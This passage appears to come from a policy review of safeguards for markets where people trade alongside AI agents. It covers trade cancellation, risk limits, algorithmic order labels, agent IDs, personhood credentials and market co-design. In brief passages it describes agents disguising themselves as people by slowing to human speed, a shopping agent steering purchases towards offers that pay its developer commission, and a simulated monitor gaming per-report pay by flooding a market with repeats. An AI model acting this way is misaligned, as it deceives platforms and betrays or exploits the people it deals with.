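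EU rules go further by requiring firms that use a market-making strategy to sign an agreement with the exchange and quote for at least half of its trading hours. But the duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including some periods of extreme volatility, and neither system forces a firm to keep buying as the market collapses.

A stronger duty would be expensive. If a rule had obliged the roughly 200 accounts of high-frequency traders and market makers to fill the gap of about 34,000 E-mini contracts in May 2010, each would have had to buy about 170 contracts, worth around $8.5 million. A further 5% fall would have cost each of them more than $400,000. Firms would charge for this risk through wider spreads on ordinary days, or leave the market.

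Schapiro also warned that placing heavy duties on some firms but not their rivals could create unfair competition and do little for the market. The specialists of 1962 had duties and bought during that year's sudden fall, which is encouraging, but they also had privileges that made up for the bad days.

A marketplace could require sellers' agents to honour a posted price for an hour, so that a person has time to think before accepting. It could also require them to serve every customer who accepts, as many cities require of taxi drivers. These rules have no obvious equivalent in bidding for work, because forcing agents to keep bidding would only add to the competition that human workers face. They also have no obvious equivalent in posting content, where the usual problem is too much material.

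### Cancelling trades afterwards

In May 2010, exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from earlier prices, which left some people with large losses. In September 2010, the SEC approved clearer rules for cancelling trades. The cut-off is usually 30% when an event affects more than 20 stocks, and between 3% and 10%, depending on the price, when it affects a single stock.

A lower cut-off helps more people but still treats almost identical sales very differently. An exchange could instead adjust prices, as futures exchanges sometimes do. For someone who sold a $40 share in a crash, and would otherwise still own it when the price recovered, the loss per share under each rule would be:

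| Price received | Cancel at 60% away | Cancel at 30% away | Raise all lower prices to $36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $0 | $0 | $4 |
| $17 | $23 | $0 | $4 |
| $30 | $10 | $10 | $4 |
| $37 | $3 | $3 | $3 |

Adjusting trade prices removes the sudden jump at the cut-off, but at buyers' expense. Someone who buys at $17 in a crash is helping to stop the fall, and may stay away next time if the exchange later raises the price to $36. Cancellation can hurt buyers even more. If an arbitrageur buys shares at $15 and sells matching futures, and the exchange cancels only the share purchase, the arbitrageur is left with a bet that prices will fall, just as they recover. Traders therefore need to know the cut-off before a crash, even though any fixed cut-off leaves some victims just outside it.

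Moise and Flaherty found no reduction in cancelled trades when price bands replaced simpler single-share pauses, even though bands should reduce the need for cancellations by blocking extreme trades in advance. However, their data didn't separate erroneous trades from those that exchanges cancelled for other reasons.

EU shoppers already have a stronger version of this protection. They can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which would cover a second snowboard that an agent bought by mistake. The right doesn't apply to purchases from private sellers, and businesses bear the cost of returns, which may raise prices. In other activities, mistakes can only be partly repaired. A platform can pay a worker who lost a job to a faulty bid, but it can't give back the time, and deleting a false post doesn't make people forget it.

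### Checks inside trading firms

Since 2010 the SEC's market access rule has required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange, which can stop a faulty program's orders before they do damage. The checks must block orders that are too large, too far from the current price or apparently duplicated, and orders that would take a customer or the firm over a set financial limit. Brokers can no longer let customers use their exchange connections without these checks.

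In August 2012, a faulty software update caused the trading firm Knight Capital's system to send millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control linking its orders to the amount of capital it could afford to risk. A working limit of, say, $50 million on its total position would have stopped the program early, without anyone having to work out what was wrong.

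The EU's MiFID II rules require trading firms to have their own trading limits and a "kill" function that immediately cancels all their unfilled orders. Exchanges must also be able to reject orders beyond set limits and halt trading after a large price move. US futures rules are looser because in 2020 the regulator, the CFTC, dropped detailed proposals for automated trading and adopted broad principles that let exchanges choose the controls.

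Warnings protect a market much less than automatic blocks on orders do. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The firm's systems blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a selling algorithm. The trader had received 711 warnings, but they appeared in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading them. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and prices fell briefly across Europe. British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024. The automatic block did far more to limit the damage than the person who was supervising the algorithm throughout.

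These checks do little harm in normal times, though a limit that is too tight can stop a market maker from trading just when others need it. They also catch only errors that look unusual, so a program that charges people slightly too much on every trade would pass them all.

Agents that shop, post or bid can have similar limits on spending, messages per hour or open bids. A platform can apply the same limit to every account, human or not, and few people would reach it. But one company could open 1,000 accounts, so the limit works only if the platform can tell who controls them.

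## Safeguards aimed at the agents and at the people

A trading pause applies equally to people and agents. Other safeguards require someone to distinguish people from agents, or to change how developers build agents. These involve a trade-off, because an agent that recognises people can either serve or exploit them more effectively. For example, a seller's agent that can identify its human customers can set aside the right amount for each of them, but pricing agents that can identify a human rival can stop that person from bringing prices down.

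Information about which orders came from people can protect or harm them, depending on who gets it. A supervisor can use it to check whether people paid more than programs did, but a trading firm can use it to charge people more.

Even a label that appears only on agents can expose which accounts belong to people. Suppose a marketplace has 190 agents and 10 people. Without labels, a randomly chosen account has a 5% chance of belonging to a person. If 90% of the agents are labelled, the unlabelled accounts are 19 agents and 10 people, so an unlabelled account has a 34% chance of belonging to a person. If every agent is labelled, that chance is 100%.

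### Labels for algorithmic orders

Exchanges partly avoid this problem by collecting labels that other traders don't see. In India, brokers attach a code to each order, and its 13th digit shows whether an algorithm placed it, according to Patankar and Rath. The label is imperfect because it also includes brokers' automatic close-outs of customers' day trades.

India has since added rules for individuals who trade through algorithms. Under SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), brokers must handle complaints and secure the connections that customers' programs use, while exchanges supervise the trading. Firms that sell "black box" algorithms, whose workings they don't disclose, must register as research analysts. The rules were due to start in August 2025, but SEBI (2025) postponed them after brokers and algorithm suppliers asked for more time. The rules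 became fully compulsory on 1 April 2026, according to Outlook Money's *Sebi pushes back retail algo trading rollout*. Since then, algorithmic orders have also carried a unique ID from the exchange, according to Sahi's *SEBI algo trading rules 2026*, a guide for retail traders.

EU rules require firms to flag orders that form part of a market-making strategy, but it isn't always clear when such a strategy begins. *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading* (2017), a published answer from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, addresses whether a firm should start flagging when it decides to make markets or only after it signs an agreement with the exchange. ESMA returned to the meaning of "algorithmic trading" in a 2026 briefing because national supervisors were applying the rules differently.

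All these labels describe how an order arrived. A pension fund that uses a program to buy shares gets the same label as a high-frequency firm, so the label can't show whether the fund's savers got a fair price.

### IDs for AI agents

An order label only has to work within one market, but an AI agent may shop, send messages and make payments on dozens of services. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own ID. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and links to any agents it created or that created it.

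Suppose a man tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates ten more agents through different AI companies to share the work. The telephone company records each agent's ID when it calls. Investigators follow the links between the IDs back to the first agent, and the company that runs it can identify the man. Without IDs, the police could try to trace internet addresses, which might work but would probably take longer.

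The name an agent gives itself isn't enough to identify who is responsible for its actions. In an example from *How to Count AIs*, the records of a break-in show an agent that called itself a version of Claude, but this doesn't prove that Claude's developer was involved. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that copies of a model share the same digital fingerprint, so the fingerprint isn't enough either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats separate IDs for each copy, linked to the people or organisations the agents act for, as a basic control.

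A reliable ID must also withstand fraud. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can prevent much of this, but they can't stop a user from lending a valid ID to someone else or ensure that the information in an ID is true. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The certified websites turned out to be less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

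Another objection is privacy. An ID that follows an agent across services can reveal a lot about its user, even without the user's name. Advertisers could use the record of the agent's activity to steer it towards their products, and governments could demand to know who the user is. If only large companies could issue IDs, people who run agents on their own computers might also lose access to services.

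For these reasons, Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend only limited trials, mainly for agents that move large sums or contact people. Services would still accept agents without IDs but limit how often those agents could act. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale. Technical standards are also at an early stage. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) sets out one design, but it is an individual's draft that no standards body has endorsed.

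The law so far requires less. Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, due to apply from August 2026, companies must design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. They may still not know which system it is or who is responsible for it.

### Proof that a person is behind an account

A company with 1,000 accounts can get round a limit of three open bids per account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy in which an issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. They can use it to prove to a website that they are a person without revealing who they are. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records, but each can tell if the same person tries to open a second account.

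The company would now need credentials from 1,000 people to place 3,000 bids at once. If people lent theirs for $20 each, this would cost $20,000, so the credential would make cheating more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

A credential also can't show who is typing, since its owner could let an agent use the account. This hardly matters for a limit on bids, because each person still gets only three, but it is a serious problem for a discussion meant only for people. The scheme could exclude people who can't meet any issuer's requirements, such as those without identity documents. If other traders could see who had a credential, they could more easily pick out people to exploit, so the website should keep that information private.

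### Testing agents with people

Hammond and colleagues warn that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will meet both people and other agents. In the cooking game and in Diplomacy, agents trained with human data cooperated better with people than agents trained only with each other did. A test without people could have missed this difference.

Including people doesn't help if the results disappear into an average. Suppose a company compares two versions of a bargaining agent in a market where people make 5% of the deals. The figures show how much the other side gains from each deal:

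| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain for agents | $10 | $11 |
| Average gain for people | $10 | $4 |
| Average over all deals | $10 | $10.65 |
| Average if people and agents count equally | $10 | $7.50 |

The new version is 6.5% better on the overall average, but reporting people's results separately shows that their gains have fallen by 60%. The new version has a better weighted average only if people get less than one seventh of the weight.

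The test also needs to include enough deals with people. In 1,000 randomly chosen deals, only about 50 would involve a person. If gains typically vary by $10 from deal to deal, the average for people has a margin of error of about $2.80, compared with $0.64 for agents. The company could easily overlook a loss of a dollar or two unless it deliberately tested more deals with people.

Once a company can see who is doing badly, it can give them more weight. The autocomplete system that Hashimoto and colleagues trained mainly on its largest errors kept more of its worst-served users, at little cost to the rest. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, propose a floor instead. A designer would choose the rules that

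maximise *J*, subject to *U*ₕ ≥ *F*ₕ for every person *h*,

where *J* is a score for the whole market, *U*ₕ is how well the person does and *F*ₕ is the least they should get, such as what they get in the existing market. With a floor of $10, the company would have to reject the new bargaining agent however much other agents gained from it.

A floor for every individual is very strict, since a small loss to one person would block a large gain for everyone else. A floor for people as a group would be easier to apply but could hide harm to some of them. And a floor set at today's level does not help people who already fare badly in the market.

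Chen and colleagues' own results show why the separate figures are needed. In simulated markets with Claude models as traders, collecting orders into batches raised the overall score but did not protect slow traders.

### Places reserved for people

A service can give agents a separate way to connect without making anyone prove they are human. Chan and colleagues (2025) call this an agent channel. Agents that use it get a simpler interface and can make many requests, while the ordinary website limits how quickly anyone can act. If a harmful message starts spreading from agent to agent, the service can close the channel while people keep using the website.

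A separate channel for agents works only while they have a reason to use it. An agent that gains from passing as a person can use the ordinary website and slow down to human speed. As agents get better at using websites designed for people, they also gain less from the channel's simpler interface.

A market that excludes all agents loses the liquidity they provide. But in Corgnet and colleagues' experiment, people earned about as much without the passive program as with it, so they might not lose much by trading among themselves. Excluding agents would also make cheating unusually profitable, because a single disguised program would have no other programs competing with it for out-of-date offers.

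Employers may have their own reasons to keep jobs open for people. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models a firm whose experienced staff produce 30 units per period with AI and have a 7% chance of leaving. Trainees cost 3 units per period and add nothing while the experienced staff are there. The firm still does best by hiring trainees, who can take over later, and having them work without AI, because they learn slightly faster that way. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that the firm can't hire experienced staff from elsewhere. The same reasoning could apply to people who supervise agents, since that job also takes time to learn.

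### India's limits on short-dated options

In November 2024 SEBI restricted some of the contracts on which individuals were losing most, and the limits applied to both people and programs. Each exchange could now offer weekly contracts on only one share index. The minimum contract size rose to ₹15–20 lakh (a lakh is 100,000), and option sellers had to put up more money on the day the contracts expired.

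Patankar and Rath report that the number of active traders fell by 25.4%, from 6.75 million in July–September 2024 to 5.04 million in January–March 2025. Daily turnover in index options fell by 17% at first, but between October 2025 and March 2026 it was 24% higher than before the measures. Weekly contracts' share of that turnover dropped from 98% to 82%, then returned to about 97% as trading moved to the weekly contracts that remained. Trading on the day of expiry, when prices are most volatile, did fall, from 70% of turnover in the year to March 2025 to 59% in the next.

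Patankar and Rath don't claim that the measures caused these changes. The number of traders had already begun to fall, and the government had raised the tax on these trades in October 2024. Options on individual stocks offer a rough comparison, because the tax rise affected them too, while SEBI's limits mainly targeted index contracts. The number of people trading index options fell by 26.8%, compared with 9.4% for stock options. The gap suggests that the limits had some effect, but the two groups of traders may also have reacted differently to the tax.

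One objection to a minimum contract size is that it protects people by shutting them out. Most individual traders lose money on these contracts, so many of those who left are probably better off. But the minimum excludes people by how much they can afford, whatever their reason for trading. Suppose a woman owns ₹5 lakh of shares and wants an option that pays out if the market falls. If the smallest contract covers ₹15 lakh and costs 1% of that, she has to pay ₹15,000 for three times the protection she needs.

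Those who stay may also take larger risks. Average turnover per trader in index options rose by 12%, although this could be because the smallest traders had left. British rules leave more choice to the customer. Firms that sell contracts for difference must publish the share of retail accounts that lose money. This helps only people who read the figure and don't assume they will be the exception.

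### An agent for everyone

People could also use capable agents of their own to deal with other agents. In Project Swap, a trial described by Chen and colleagues, AI agents traded books on behalf of 201 people. The result scored 0.55 out of a possible 0.89, based on the participants' own rankings of the books. About 85% of the shortfall, or about 0.29, arose because the agents didn't represent people's preferences accurately, and imperfect trading accounted for the remaining 0.05 or so.

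An agent also needs to be loyal to its user. Lawyers and trustees owe their clients a duty of loyalty, so they must put the client's interests first and can't secretly profit from the relationship. Suppose a shopping agent can buy the same kettle from one shop for $48 or from another for $50, and the second shop pays the agent's developer a $3 commission. A loyal agent would buy the $48 kettle. Brokers who receive payment for order flow face a similar conflict when they choose a wholesaler.

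AI agents aren't legal persons, so a duty of loyalty would have to fall on the companies that provide them. To enforce it, a customer would need records of what the agent did and which offers it turned down. Chan and colleagues suggest that linking an agent to its user's legal identity could at least help show that the agent made a contract on the user's behalf. But loyalty to the user doesn't protect the person on the other side of the deal, and a perfectly loyal agent may bargain harder against someone who has no agent.

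Loyal agents can also differ in quality. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker agent got worse prices and barely noticed. Simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that a market's rules can change how much a stronger agent helps. Traders in six simulated markets used either Claude Sonnet or the smaller Claude Haiku, and the market paid a separate monitor to gather information. When the monitor earned money only for new evidence, traders with Sonnet made 12.5 units more than those with Haiku. When it earned money for every report, the gap was 2.9 units, small enough to be due to chance.

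When the monitor was paid for every report in the larger simulation with simpler agents, it flooded the market with repeated reports, and the number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.8 to 2.2 per market. A smaller gap between traders isn't much of an improvement if the market works badly. Giving everyone the same agent would be the most direct way to equalise quality, but then everyone's agent could make the same mistake at once.

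### Designing markets for people and agents together

Chen and colleagues' main proposal, published in November 2026, is to design the whole market around the people and agents in it. They divide a market's work into supplying liquidity, producing information, deciding outcomes and matching orders. Learning agents could do or adjust any of these jobs, and designers would tune them together.

The test used 40 simulated prediction markets, where traders bet on whether certain events would happen. Tuning each job separately gave an average market score of 2.62. Tuning them together on the same budget raised the average to 4.69 and improved the score in 37 of the 40 markets. The results depended heavily on who was trading. With these simpler agents, batch auctions turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 units into a gain of 9.2, but made no difference in markets without slow traders.

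This partly resolves the dilemma over recognition. A designer can choose batch auctions knowing only that some participants are slow, without identifying them to anyone. But the benefit to slow traders disappeared with Claude agents, so a rule that works with one population may need retesting when the agents change.

The proposal has other weaknesses. Rules that keep adapting are hard for people to understand, so Chen and colleagues would allow changes only between contracts and on a public schedule. A company that both traded and decided outcomes could cheat, so they would separate those roles. No real people have taken part in the tests.

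### When people buy only from each other

Yang and colleagues also published a model in November 2026 in which people do best by refusing to buy from AI. Two people, here called Ann and Ben, share an economy with an AI agent and a single unit of money. Whoever has the money can spend it on someone's services, and each purchase brings the buyer a benefit:

| Buyer | Buys from Ann | Buys from Ben | Buys from the AI |
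|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 5 | 100 |
| Ben | 100 | – | 80 |
| AI | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |

Once the AI has the money, it always does best to keep it by buying from itself. If Ann buys from the AI, she therefore gets 100 once and nothing afterwards. If she buys from Ben, he spends the money on her services in the next round, and she can buy from him again in the round after that. Let *γ* be how much she values a benefit one round from now, compared with the same benefit today. Buying from Ben is then worth

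5 + 5*γ*² + 5*γ*⁴ + … = 5/(1 − *γ*²).

This is more than 100 only if *γ* is above about 0.975. Ann has to be very patient, because even without discounting she needs 20 purchases from Ben, over 39 rounds, to match one purchase from the AI.

The result depends on money paid to the AI never returning to people. If the AI always spent it on Ann's services, she could buy from the AI every other round and get 100 each time, 20 times as much as from Ben. But actual AI companies have owners, employees and suppliers, who spend much of what they receive on other people's work. The model therefore supports keeping AI earnings in circulation among people, through wages, ownership or taxes, more than it supports a boycott. Doing so would become more urgent if AI systems controlled their own money and had little need of people.

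### How strong is the evidence?

The table ranks the safeguards by how well researchers have tested them, from strongest to weakest:

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing agents with human data | Experiments in which people played games with different agents | Research |
| More weight for the worst-served | An experiment with 1,000 workers, with later rounds simulated | Research |
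| Roles reserved for people | The closing and reopening of New York's trading floor, with mixed results | In force on that exchange |
| Limits on risky contracts | Trading figures from before and after India's measures | In force |
| An agent for everyone | Small trials with real people | Early trials |
| Labels for algorithmic orders | Useful to supervisors, but little evidence that people get better results | In force |
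| Joint design of markets | Simulations | Proposal |
| Agent IDs, personhood credentials and agent channels | Comparisons with existing identity and security systems | Proposals |
| A duty of loyalty for AI agents | Comparison with human professions | Proposal |

Labels and IDs rank low partly because few people have tried to measure their effects, though doing so needn't be difficult. *Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market in which people bid for computer games, some designed by people with an AI's help and others by an AI alone. Only some of the bidders learn which games are which, so the researchers can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the game's quality. A marketplace could test agent IDs the same way, by showing them to a random half of its customers and comparing what each half pays.
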